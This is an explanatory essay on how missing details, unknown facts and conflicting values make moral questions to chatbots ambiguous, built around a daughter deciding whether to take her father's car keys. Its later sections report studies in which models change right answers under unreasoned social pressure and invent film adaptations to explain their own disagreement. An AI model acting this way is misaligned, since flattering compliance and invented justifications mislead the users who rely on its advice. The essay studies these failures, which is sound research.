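# Missing details, unknown facts and conflicting values: three sources of ambiguity in moral questions put to language models

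## What are the three sources of ambiguity in a moral question?

A moral question is ambiguous when it has no clear answer as posed. People put many such questions to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The ambiguity can have three sources. In underspecification, the asker has left out a detail that matters. In empirical uncertainty, the answer depends on a fact that nobody in the conversation knows. In value conflict, considerations that each carry moral weight favour different actions, even when the facts are known. Distinguishing these sources is useful because a question to the asker can supply a missing detail and an investigation can turn up an unknown fact, but neither resolves a conflict of values.

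### One question in three versions

Suppose a daughter asks a chatbot, "My father has dementia and still drives. Should I take his keys?" She doesn't mention how far the dementia has advanced, whether he has had accidents, or whether he gets lost on the way home, though she very probably knows. The answer depends heavily on these details. According to *Psychiatric disorders*, guidance for doctors from Britain's driver licensing agency, the DVLA, poor short-term memory, disorientation and a lack of insight and judgement "almost certainly mean no fitness to drive". A person in early dementia who keeps enough skill and declines slowly may still get a licence, subject to yearly review. If he drives a bus or a lorry, the agency refuses or revokes that licence on the diagnosis alone.

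Several different fathers fit her message, and good advice about one of them is bad advice about another. A completion is a fuller version of a scenario that stays consistent with everything the original says. A scenario is underspecified when its completions call for different verdicts and the asker can say which completion is hers. Her message also leaves out the colour of the car, but that detail wouldn't change the verdict. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that learns to ask about missing context, and uses the example of offering someone a cup of coffee. Doing so is courteous with a colleague and irresponsible with a toddler, so "Who did you offer it to?" is worth asking, while "When did you offer it?" usually isn't.

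In the second version, the daughter tells the chatbot all she can. Her father has early Alzheimer's disease, he has had no accidents, he drives to the shops and to his brother's house, and his doctor is unsure. Neither she nor the chatbot knows how likely he is to crash. Camilleri and Whitehead (2023) reviewed research on groups of drivers in *Driving Assessment for Persons with Dementia* and found that it gives only rough guidance. In one earlier review they discuss, every study that took its crash counts from caregivers found more crashes among drivers with dementia, but only one of the three that used state crash records did. People with dementia also tend to drive less, which lowers their crash counts without making each mile safer. Another review found that the risk in Alzheimer's disease rises with severity and becomes unacceptable above a certain score on a clinical scale, but the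 daughter can learn little from that about one man in the early stage. This is empirical uncertainty, in which the asker has described the situation as fully as she can but a fact that matters is unknown to everyone in the conversation.

In the third version, suppose the father has taken a driving assessment and everyone trusts the result more than a real one would deserve. His risk of a serious crash is modestly above that of other men his age. His daughter now has to weigh his independence against the safety of other people on the road. Camilleri and Whitehead cite a systematic review that linked giving up driving in old age with a lower perceived quality of life, depression, isolation and a greater risk of entering an institution. In *Post-diagnostic support in Australia*, a study of people recently diagnosed with dementia and their carers, carers described persuading relatives to stop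 driving and hiding the keys, and one man with dementia told the researchers, "I do not want giving up driving". But pedestrians never agreed to carry extra risk for the father's sake. The daughter can know all of this and still not know what to do. In a value conflict, the relevant facts are fixed, but considerations that each carry moral weight favour different actions.

Under that definition, a known probability counts as a fixed fact, even though nobody knows whether the crash will come; otherwise no decision about the future could qualify. A value conflict may still have a right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* distinguishes epistemic conflicts, where one requirement takes precedence but the agent cannot tell which, from ontological conflicts, where neither requirement overrides the other. Philosophers agree that epistemic conflicts occur but dispute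 whether ontological ones do. "Value conflict" covers both here. The daughter is in much the same position either way, because learning more about her father will not show her which consideration should take precedence.

### A test for telling them apart

The test is to imagine two kinds of help in turn. First, the asker answers every question about the case that she can. If a clear verdict follows, details were missing. If not, someone then finds out every relevant fact that anyone could discover. If that settles the question, the obstacle was an unknown fact. If the question is still hard, it involves a conflict of values or one of the less common problems described later.

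Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, ran something close to the opening step of this test on factual questions. For example, when asked "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?", a model sometimes answers Robert Borden and sometimes Arthur Meighen, because the office changed hands that July and the question doesn't specify the month. They sampled ten answers per question from two older models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, and had another model diagnose why the answers disagreed. Then they clarified the questions and sampled again. Disagreement fell sharply where the diagnosis had been an ambiguous question, but changed little where it had been missing knowledge. This is good evidence that ambiguity and missing knowledge can be distinguished in practice, at least where each clarified question has a correct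 answer.

The same fact can belong to different categories depending on who asks. Whether the father has had accidents is a missing detail if the daughter lives next door. If she lives abroad and he has never mentioned the dent in his car, it is an unknown fact, and she will guess if asked. When the daughter doesn't know a fact that the chatbot can supply, such as the rule that a British driver must tell the licensing agency about a dementia diagnosis, there is no ambiguity and the chatbot should tell her.

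### What each source calls for

When a moral question is missing a detail, the model should ask the user a clarifying question before giving a verdict. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) gives four conditions under which a clarifying question is worthwhile: a direct answer would have been wrong, the question is relevant and the user can answer it, the model could not have answered correctly without the reply, and the model knows enough to use the reply. These conditions were meant for factual questions. Moral questions seldom have an answer key, so the first condition has to become something like "the verdict would depend on the missing detail". The other three apply well to moral questions. For example, the requirement that the user can answer rules out asking the daughter for a crash probability.

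When a detail is missing, a chatbot can reasonably ask for it or answer conditionally. For example, it could tell the daughter to stop her father driving now if he gets lost or no longer notices his mistakes, and to arrange an assessment if the diagnosis is recent and he seems to be coping. Unlike a bare "it depends", this answer tells her what the decision depends on, so she can finish the reasoning herself.

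An unknown fact needs investigation. For the car-keys case, the Alzheimer's Society's *How to keep driving after a dementia diagnosis* describes a well-developed driving assessment. An occupational therapist and an advanced driving instructor spend about two hours with the driver. They take a history, set a short written test, measure his reactions on a static rig and then go out with him on public roads in a car with a second brake. Families who arrange it themselves pay £70 to £90 on average, which is very little given what is at stake. A chatbot can tell the daughter that this assessment exists.

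Until the result comes, or when no investigation is possible, people can only weigh how bad the harm would be, how likely it seems, and which precautions are easy to take and to undo. The charity's suggestions for drivers with dementia include short, familiar routes, quiet times of day, daylight and no radio. Holding on to the keys for three weeks is also much easier to reverse than selling the car.

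When values conflict, the reply should give the reasons for each option in the particular case and say what each option gives up. A good answer can then either take a stance and explain why, or leave the choice to the person asking.

Researchers who study uncertainty in language models have paired sources with responses in similar ways, mostly outside moral questions. Besides the work of Baan and Nan and their colleagues, *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around such pairings. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field for agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools.

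| Work | Unclear question | Missing knowledge | Further sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baan and colleagues | Clarify | Abstain | None |
| Nan and colleagues | Refine the question | Add the missing fact or retrain | Both at once |
| Liu and colleagues | Clarify | Retrieve documents | Limited ability: reason at greater length |
| Lin and colleagues | Clarify | Retrieve or defer | Unreliable tools, accumulated errors, other agents' mistakes |

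None of these schemes includes conflicting values, since they deal mainly with questions and tasks that have a right answer. Their "missing knowledge" is also narrower than empirical uncertainty is here. It usually means that the model doesn't know something that is on record somewhere, so looking it up or saying "I don't know" is an adequate response. A father's chance of crashing next winter is not on record, and abstention (declining to answer) does not help his daughter.

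Lin and colleagues note that a method which compresses different kinds of uncertainty into one number cannot by itself identify the right response, and this applies directly to moral questions. A model can tell from a low confidence score, or from high entropy (meaning that the possible verdicts are widely spread), that something is unsettled, but not whether to ask for missing details, investigate unknown facts or lay out a conflict between values.

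### When the response does not fit the source

Suppose the father has got lost twice this month and no longer notices his own mistakes, but the daughter didn't think to mention it. The chatbot replies with a paragraph on minimising harm, a paragraph on respect for autonomy and a closing remark that reasonable people disagree. All of this might be accurate, but she comes away believing that her father's case is highly debatable when there is very little to disagree about. The chatbot could have asked one clarifying question instead, which would have been shorter and far more useful.

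The opposite mistake is to question the user about a gap that lies elsewhere. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user clearly asks for the best yoga class in New York, but the documents supplied with the request concern London, so a model may ask, "Are you referring to London?" Baan and colleagues saw models name different actors for one role across sampled answers, then invent film adaptations that would make the question ambiguous and so explain the disagreement. In the car-keys case, the equivalent is to ask the daughter, "How likely is he to have an accident?" She will try to help by making up a number, and the verdict will then rest on it.

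Mistaking an unknown fact for a conflict of values, or the reverse, mostly wastes time. A family can argue for months about a father's autonomy when a two-hour assessment would have ended the argument. Or it can send him for a second and a third assessment after the risk is clear, because another test is easier to face than the decision, even though no test can determine how much his independence is worth.

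A model can also give advice without addressing the ambiguity. Baan and colleagues found that six models, the strongest of them Gemini 2.5 Flash, clarified or abstained on only 3% of questions by default, although more than half of the questions were ambiguous. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with ambiguous social situations: in 63 of 72 responses, GPT, Gemini and Claude models recommended an action that presupposed one reading of events. One user wondered whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it, and Gemini suggested "a direct, but gentle, conversation". The study counts this as settling on one reading too early. That seems a little harsh, since talking to the friend is also how the user would find out. Advice to investigate is a fitting response to an unknown fact, and a count of recommendations that includes such advice will overstate the problem.

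### Mixed cases, and other kinds of trouble

Real questions usually involve more than one of these sources. The daughter's original message leaves out the stage of her father's illness. Even if she supplied it, the risk would be uncertain, and if the risk were known, his independence would still matter. Asking for the missing details is normally the best place to start because it takes little effort and may make the other steps unnecessary. If he is disoriented at the wheel, for example, it is clear without an assessment that he should stop driving. Urgency can change the order. If he is about to drive the grandchildren home, the sensible reply is to advise her to keep the keys tonight and discuss the details later. The sources also affect one another. How much risk is too much is partly a question of value, which is one reason some philosophers doubt that facts and values can be neatly separated.

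These three sources don't cover every case. Vague words can also make a question ambiguous. The daughter could know every fact about her father's driving and still find no sharp answer to "Is he safe?", because "safe" has no exact boundary. Another source is the model's own limits. Liu and colleagues include cases where the model gets the answer wrong even though it is in the documents the model was given. The remedy in those cases is longer reasoning or a stronger model. This source should shrink as models improve, but there is no reason to expect the same of conflicts between values.

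Philosophers of decision make finer distinctions. Bradley and Drechsler, in *Types of Uncertainty*, distinguish ordinary uncertainty about the state of the world from ethical uncertainty, in which an agent cannot assign precise utilities (numbers for how good or bad an outcome is) to the consequences. They add option uncertainty, where the agent doesn't know exactly what an act would lead to in each state of the world, and state space uncertainty, where she is unsure how to list all the possible states. It is easy to overlook this last kind. A daughter who can answer every question about crashes may still have an incomplete list of dangers, because she may never consider that her father could get lost. Camilleri and Whitehead cite a study that found 207 articles over ten years about drivers with dementia who got lost. Searchers found 32 of the drivers dead.

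### One judge's uncertainty and disagreement between people

These three sources make a question hard for a single judge. Disagreement between judges is different, and either can occur without the other. If a hundred people answer the third version of the car-keys question, fifty may say "take them" and fifty "leave them", all without hesitation. Or all hundred may be torn but, if forced to choose, might also split evenly, giving the same tally.

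A split can also come from any of the three sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* contrasts clashes in moral sensibility with differences about matters of fact. Missing details can also cause a split, because people fill the gaps differently without saying so and then judge different cases. If one reader of the daughter's message pictures a man who can't find his own street and another pictures a man who sometimes forgets a name, their opposite verdicts may be compatible.

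Duties can also conflict without any disagreement. The daughter may have a duty to protect other road users, while her uncle has promised to help his brother keep the car. They cannot both succeed, even if they agree about every fact and principle. The encyclopedia's entry on dilemmas calls this an interpersonal moral conflict, as opposed to a conflict within one agent.

Reporting that people are divided over taking the keys belongs to descriptive ethics, the study of what people value, while judging whether this daughter should take them belongs to normative ethics. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 did not define the terms they used, and that several produced normative judgements from purely descriptive data. A chatbot that learned from people's votes can easily mix up the two as well. It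 may answer "opinions differ" when the daughter asked what to do, or turn a 60–40 split among strangers into advice about her father.

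## Can unknown facts be separated from conflicting values?

The test for telling the three sources apart assumes that something can remain after every discoverable fact is known, and that this remainder is a different kind of problem. Many statisticians and economists work as if this were false. They usually hold that one set of probabilities can represent all of a person's uncertainty, so someone who doesn't know what to do only needs better probabilities. *Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2014) argues against that view.

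They sort uncertainty by the judgement it affects. Modal uncertainty is about what is possible, empirical uncertainty is about what is the case, and normative uncertainty is about what is desirable or ought to be the case. Any of these can remain after the others are resolved. In their example, a buyer choosing between a Porsche and a Ferrari can look up how fast each car goes. But a buyer who knows both specifications by heart and still can't say whether speed matters more than comfort has what they call "pure value uncertainty".

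Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values can each vary in severity, from certainty to complete ignorance. In between are mild uncertainty, where there is enough information for a precise judgement, and severe uncertainty, where there is only enough for an imprecise one. The daughter deciding about the car keys might have a good estimate of her father's crash risk but only a vague sense of what his independence is worth, or the other way round.

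Some questions that sound like value questions are empirical. For example, whether the father would become depressed if she took his car keys doesn't depend on what anyone cares about, even though she may never find out the answer.

Someone who believes in objective moral facts can treat normative uncertainty as a kind of empirical uncertainty. On this view, the daughter is unsure whether it is true that her father's independence outweighs a small risk to strangers, much as she is unsure whether it will rain. Bradley and Drechsler don't rule this out, but they argue that it makes her uncertainty more severe. She now needs a probability for a moral proposition, and evidence about such propositions is much harder to find than evidence about rain. They compare this to sweeping dirt from under one part of a carpet to another. The reclassification also makes very little practical difference, because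 a driving assessor can't report on moral facts even if they exist.

Another way to reduce values to facts is to say that the person is unsure of her own preferences. This describes choosing a car reasonably well. It is a worse description of choosing between learning the violin and learning to fence, because whichever she takes up will shape what she comes to enjoy. It also does not address what she *should* prefer, if that is what she is asking.

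*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives a clearer moral example. Alice has £20, which she can spend on a pleasant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows everything relevant about what the money would do, but she doesn't know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she doesn't know how strong her duties to distant strangers are.

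### The car keys in numbers

Let *p* be the chance that the father causes a serious crash in the coming year, *H* the badness of such a crash, and *L* the badness of a year without his independence. A simple rule is to take the keys if

*p* × *H* > *L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* / *H*.

Only the ratio of *H* to *L* matters, so nobody has to put an absolute number on either harm. The figures below are invented for illustration.

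Suppose the family agrees that a crash would be 200 times as bad as the loss of independence. The threshold is then 1/200, or 0.5% a year. If estimates of the father's risk run from 0.1% to 2%, the choice is still unsettled because the family doesn't know the risk precisely enough. The expected harm of letting him drive is a fifth of *L* if the risk is 0.1%, so he should keep driving, but four times *L* if it is 2%, so he should stop.

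Suppose instead that everyone agrees that the risk of a crash is 0.5%, but the daughter thinks a crash would be 1,000 times as bad as the loss of independence and her uncle thinks it would be 50 times as bad. The risk is above her threshold of 0.1% and below his of 2%, so they disagree about the keys even though they agree about the risk.

The table gives the expected harm of a crash as a multiple of *L*. The rule favours taking the keys when this multiple is above 1 and leaving them when it is below 1.

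| Yearly crash risk | Crash 50 times as bad | Crash 200 times as bad | Crash 1,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 1 | 5 |
| 2% | 1 | 4 | 20 |

Reading along a row varies the values with the facts fixed, and reading down a column varies the facts with the values fixed, so in this sense the two sources can be separated cleanly. But whether either one affects the decision depends on the other. If an assessment put the risk at 3%, the daughter and her uncle would both take the keys, even though they would still disagree about values. Someone who thinks a crash is 2,000 times as bad would take the keys at any risk between 0.1% and 2%, so an assessment within that range would not change her decision. A question therefore shouldn't be labelled "factual" or "moral" once and for all. A chatbot can usefully work out whether differences in the facts or in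 the values, within the range that is really in doubt, would change the answer.

The daughter can also decide without knowing the exact risk if she can assign probabilities to its possible values. If she thinks 0.1% and 2% are equally likely, her overall estimate is their average, 1.05%. With the ratio at 200, that is high enough to justify taking the keys.

If she can't put odds on it, she has to reason with the whole range. She could compare the worst expected result of each option, a rule that Bradley and Drechsler discuss. The worst expected loss is four times *L* if she leaves the keys and *L* if she takes them, so under this rule she takes them. Bradley and Drechsler consider the rule arguably too cautious and also mention others, such as averaging across the range. The facts about the father's driving don't determine which rule she should use, so even a case that begins with only an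 unknown fact can end with a question about how cautious to be.

### Doubt between moral views and conflict within one

The daughter might believe there is a correct ratio but not know what it is. She would have a different problem if she were quite sure of her moral view but that view supplied no ratio.

MacAskill and colleagues mainly address doubt about which moral view is correct. They imagine a person who has some credence (degree of belief) in several moral theories, each of which ranks her options by "choiceworthiness", the strength of the reasons for choosing them. By default, they advise picking the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which means averaging over theories much as one averages over possible outcomes.

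This is harder than averaging over crash risks because the result depends on which loss both views are assumed to weigh equally. Suppose the risk of a crash is 0.5% and the daughter gives equal credence to a ratio of 50 and a ratio of 1,000. If losing independence counts as 1 on both views, a crash counts as 50 on the first and 1,000 on the second. The net benefit of taking the car keys is then 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 on the first view and 5 − 1 = 4 on the second. The average is about 1.6, so she should take them. If a crash instead counts as 1,000 on both views, losing independence counts as 20 on the first and 1 on the second. The net benefit is then 5 − 20 = −15 on the first and 5 − 1 = 4 on the second. The average is −5.5, so she should leave them.

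Her credences, the risk and both ratios are the same in each calculation. The answer flips because of an assumption about what the two views have in common, and nothing she could learn about her father is relevant to that assumption. The problem doesn't arise when she averages over a risk of 0.1% and a risk of 2%, because the harm of a crash is the same in both. MacAskill and colleagues devote a chapter to comparisons between theories and depart from their default where the expectation isn't well defined. This seems good evidence that moral doubt differs from doubt about facts, even for someone who wants to treat the two alike.

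Conflict within a single view has a different structure. A pluralist holds that several things matter and none reduces to the others, so her view may rank some pairs of options and leave others unranked. MacAskill and colleagues call this incomplete ranking a preorder, and note that a theory on which some values are incomparable would naturally produce one. The daughter can hold this view with complete confidence, and then she has no credences left to adjust.

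The philosopher Isaac Levi built a theory of choice around this situation in *Hard Choices* (1986). He rejected the assumption that an agent always has a single ranking of her values. He argued that people often have to choose before they have balanced their values, and that a rational act then only has to be "admissible", not the best.

Chang (2017), in a paper also titled *Hard Choices*, goes further and argues that ignorance isn't what makes the typical hard choice hard. She relies mainly on the small improvement argument. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and find that neither tastes better to you. If they were equally good, improving the pie with whipped cream should make it better than the sorbet. But you may taste the improved pie and still find neither better, in which case the sorbet and the original pie weren't equal. You are also missing no information, because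 you are the authority on how something tastes to you right now.

Chang concludes that the options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She adds that comparing things does not require a shared unit of measurement. For example, no unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement clearly does more for a person's well-being.

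The same argument can be applied to the car keys. The daughter finds neither option better. Then the council offers her father free taxi rides, which makes taking the keys somewhat less bad, and she still finds neither better. If she is right about both comparisons, the options were not balanced on an exact threshold. The single figure of 0.5% becomes a band, perhaps from 0.2% to 1%, within which the reasons don't determine which option is better.

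It is less clear that the argument carries over to moral questions. The daughter is the authority on how a pie tastes to her, but not on how much a pedestrian's safety matters, so she could be overlooking a correct answer. Chang replies that people can be practically certain that neither option is better, even if they don't know it beyond doubt. She also concedes that such certainty is harder to reach when more is at stake, and that hard choices usually involve ignorance too.

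According to a rival account, it is indeterminate which option is better. Chang rejects this account because a person could then rationally settle the matter in any arbitrary way, which ignores how hard the choice is. Williams (2016) defends it in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*. He accepts the basic features Chang identifies in such decisions, but argues that indeterminate cases where no values conflict have exactly the same features.

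### Where facts and values run together

A persistent objection is that values already help decide what counts as a fact. Before anyone can treat "he is safe to drive" as a fact, someone has to decide that there is enough evidence for it, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Chang's examples, a person on the way to work who is fairly sure she turned off the kitchen lights can carry on, but if she is equally sure that she didn't leave her baby in a closed car, she should go back and check, even though her evidence might be equally strong in both cases.

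The usual reply is that the assessor can report a risk of 0.5%, without declaring the father safe or unsafe, and leave the family to decide what to do. Having the grandchildren in the car doesn't raise that figure. A critic can answer that the assessor still had to decide that two hours of observation were enough to report any figure, and that this decision reflected the stakes. That objection is fair but limited. The stakes affect when she stops observing and how confidently she reports, but she can disclose both by saying how long she watched him and giving a range. The objection does rule out reporting only "safe", because the family can't tell from that how much risk she was willing to accept on their behalf.

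Words such as "cruel" can also make facts and values hard to separate. When the uncle says that taking the keys would be cruel, he is both describing the act and condemning it. It often helps to ask what he has in mind. He may expect his brother to stop leaving the house, or think that there is a gentler way to keep everyone safe. Those are factual claims that the family can look into. He may also think that nobody should treat a proud man like a child, whatever the benefits. Some philosophers doubt that every such word can be fully separated into a neutral description and an attitude. They may be right, but the family only needs to find the parts that someone could check.

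*H* and *L* can be unpacked in the same way. *L* includes a guess about how the father would cope, and *H* includes a guess about how bad a typical crash is, although both look like pure values. Bradley and Drechsler suggest describing a consequence in more detail until only value uncertainty is left. This works in principle, but they admit that nobody can list every contingency, and a rough description of an outcome ("he loses his independence") always leaves some facts unknown.

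### What people turn out to disagree about

Moral disputes may also rest on factual premises that neither side has examined. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out how often this happens in public arguments about the risks of AI. They used interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long conversations with scientists, engineers and company founders.

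They break each speaker's argument into five kinds of premise. In the car-keys case, "he got lost in March" would be a current fact, "he will be worse by winter" a forecast, "losing the car will make him depressed" a causal belief, a statement of what counts as "safe" a definition, and "his independence is worth some risk" an evaluation. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, independently extract the premises, including unstated ones, and a third, GPT-4.1, compares their results and produces a final version. The same three models then find the premises that clash between paired optimists and pessimists whose conclusions contradict each other. A clash counts as a "root" if it would remain after the pair had settled their other differences.

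The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree in a way that is typical of the debate on existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, while Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and leave no second chance. OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but they have four root disagreements. Two are causal, such as whether displaced workers will recover without government help. The other two are evaluative, such as whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action on behalf of those it harms.

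The root disagreements across all the disagreeing pairs divided as follows. The figures in brackets show each kind's share of the premises the speakers used, which is roughly the share of disagreements we would expect if people disagreed about all premises equally. Definitions make up the remainder.

| Debate | Current facts | Forecasts | Causal beliefs | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 19.0% (38.6%) | 25.7% (10.7%) | 40.1% (28.6%) | 11.1% (16.6%) |
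| Jobs | 7.5% (33.8%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 6.7% (15.8%) |
| Human relationships | 6.9% (34.2%) | 10.7% (12.1%) | 42.3% (24.0%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

Koçak and colleagues describe the 33.4% as a share of all disagreements in that debate, not only of root disagreements. Empirical matters, meaning current facts, forecasts and causal beliefs, account for about 85% of the root disagreements on existential risk and 93% of those on jobs, but only about 60% of those on human relationships. In the relationships debate, people often disagree about what counts as real connection. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes companion chatbots, points to measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the measurements but doubts that a bond with a machine is the good they are supposed to measure.

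One objection is that speakers leave their values unsaid. Koçak and colleagues found that 42.5% of evaluative premises were implicit, compared with about 9% of factual ones. They respond that their method recovers implicit premises, and that an earlier project, in which opposing experts worked together for months, also found that the experts differed mainly in their causal models and forecasts.

This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't cover a disagreement like the one between the daughter and her uncle. They accept each other's evaluative premises, that crashes are terrible and independence is valuable, but disagree about how much weight to give one against the other, and neither has ever stated that weighting. Two people who both call extinction unacceptable may also differ a great deal over how small a risk of it they would accept for the benefits of AI. Counting clashes between premises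 could easily miss such disagreements, so the low figures for evaluations are probably underestimates.

There are other reasons for caution. The main result depends on how disagreements were sorted, but the two doctoral students who accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation checked only the extraction. The relationships debate is small, so its excess of evaluative disagreement could be due to chance. The scheme also has no separate category for disputes about whether evidence is good enough. When such disputes appeared among the 31 of 21,524 labels that fell outside the five types, Koçak and colleagues counted them as evaluative, and they suggest that future work treat them as a separate dimension. This coding problem is an instance of the objection from stakes, although it doesn't seem to have caused much trouble.

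*TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) holds an argument's premises fixed and has a language model assess them from up to three of six political worldviews, such as libertarian or ecological social-democrat. It then sorts the differences into value conflicts, differences of definition, differences of priority and "assumption gaps". The last category includes both empirical and normative assumptions, so it combines the two kinds of assumption that a user would most want to separate. In a study, 52 participants found the analysis of differences fairly easy to follow (4.07 out of 5), but the study didn't test whether the analysis was correct.

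### How people and models respond to each

People react to unknown odds even when no values are in dispute. The classic evidence is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiment, which Bradley and Drechsler recount. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single guess about the urn supports both choices. Someone who prefers red to black should think there are fewer than 30 black balls and therefore more than 30 yellow ones, which makes "red or yellow" the better bet. People seem to be choosing the bets whose odds they know. When later experimenters let subjects reconsider, the subjects stuck to their choices.

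Similarly, when a choice is closer to a moral one, unknown facts can make people more likely to do nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1990 study by Ritov and Baron in which ambiguity about a vaccine's risks made people more reluctant to vaccinate.

Lee and colleagues then assume that conflicting moral outlooks might have the same effect on language models. They wrote two versions of each dilemma. For example, in one version, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if you tell him to. In the other, he will do it unless you stop him. A model that answers "no" to both prefers inaction itself, since the two answers lead to opposite outcomes for the deer. They used a model playing five moral philosophers to select 218 dilemmas on which the philosophies favoured opposite outcomes. On average, eight models answered "no" to both versions about 30% of the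 time on these dilemmas and about 12% of the time on a sample of the rejected dilemmas.

This suggests that conflict between values is also associated with inaction, but the dilemmas vary the framing and not the probabilities, so they don't directly compare value conflict with unknown risk. A daughter who leaves the car keys on the hook may do so because nobody knows the risk or because she can't rank the values, and her choice alone doesn't show which.

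Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, compared how far social pressure moves models' answers to factual and moral questions. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two options. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark with a labelled answer for every item. They then asked each question again with a note that experts or a majority favoured one of the options. The note gave no reasons, and the favoured option was sometimes the labelled answer and sometimes the other one.

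On factual questions, strongly worded notes led models to correct 40.2% of their wrong answers and to change 31.8% of their right answers to wrong ones. The ratio of the first rate to the second averaged 1.58 across models. On moral questions the rates were 36.8% and 37.1%, with an average ratio of 1.04. GPT-4o was more than three times as likely to follow a helpful note as a misleading one on factual questions, but only 1.17 times as likely on moral ones. Models followed both kinds of note more often when asked to reason first and less often when told to judge independently, but neither instruction significantly changed the moral ratio. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models lack a stable internal reference against which to check what others say about moral questions.

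A simpler explanation for the moral ratio is that, before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral labels only about as often as chance (50.3% of the time). If a model's answers carry no information about the labels, sorting them into "right" and "wrong" is more or less random. Notes should then move both groups equally often, giving a ratio near 1 however the model responds to social pressure. GPT-4o also scored 48.6%, oddly below the smallest Llama model at 53.4%, which makes it fairly likely that the question format or the labels were at fault.

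How often models change their answers, in any direction, doesn't depend on the labels in the same way. Of the high-confidence answers that matched the label, misleading notes overturned 41.2% on moral questions and 19.3% on factual ones. That gap is large, but it comes from seven models and wasn't statistically significant across them. Kim and Flanigan write that misleading notes did more damage on moral questions in all nine models, but their model-by-model results show this for only seven. In the two smaller Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, the notes did more damage on factual questions.

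Even a solid difference would need careful interpretation, because it isn't obvious how a good adviser should respond to such notes. Expert agreement about a fact is evidence, so changing one's mind in response can be sensible. But a majority may think the father should keep his keys because they know something about drivers like him, or only because of the weight they give to independence, and the note in the experiment didn't specify which.

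## How can the sources be measured apart?

Someone who studies a language model from outside has little to go on except its answers. The simplest approach is to put the same moral question to it many times and see how much the verdicts vary. The usual measure of that spread is entropy. If the model says "take the keys" with probability *p* and "leave them" otherwise, the entropy of its verdict in bits is

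−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

This comes to 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and to 1 if it gives each verdict half the time.

Suppose a model's answers to the daughter's original message are evenly split because half assume that her father gets lost and half assume that he copes well. Suppose its answers are also evenly split on the version where everyone knows the risk and she only has to weigh independence against safety. Both questions score 1 bit, although the daughter could settle only the first by adding a sentence.

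A low score can mislead too. If the model assumes the same details about the father every time, its verdict never varies and the entropy is 0, even though her message fits several fathers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared common uncertainty scores across different kinds of question and found this pattern. The scores worked best when the only problem was a gap in the model's knowledge. Ambiguous questions got lower scores than questions the model answered wrongly, and questions with several valid answers got scores that were too high. A moral question can have both a missing detail and several defensible answers, so the two errors may cancel out.

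### The usual two-way split

Machine-learning researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of predicting a fair coin flip, where no further information would let a model do better than 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge that more training data or better examples could fill.

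This split doesn't separate the three sources of moral ambiguity, because all three can count as aleatoric. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) gives "ambiguous inputs or conflicting annotations" as examples of aleatoric uncertainty. The first is a missing detail, and the second arises when people with different values label the same case. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives tomorrow's temperature as another example, which is an unknown fact. So the label "aleatoric" doesn't help a chatbot choose a response any more than a single score does. The epistemic label mostly covers recorded facts that the model never learned, such as the rule about reporting a dementia diagnosis.

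Another problem is that researchers often define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, yet the daughter can supply a missing detail in one sentence. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position* that uncertainty from an underspecified question becomes reducible as soon as the model can ask about it. They also show that the definitions contradict one another in very simple cases. For example, a learner may have ruled out every possibility except that an event is certain to happen or that it is certain not to. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the remaining hypotheses would say the learner's is at its maximum, while those who define it by how many hypotheses remain would say the learner has almost none.

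Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two ranked cases almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Lin and colleagues describe a further problem with language models. The standard formula measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement among many plausible versions of a model. A company deploys only one version, so there is no disagreement to measure, and the formula counts all of the model's uncertainty as aleatoric even when it comes from a lack of knowledge.

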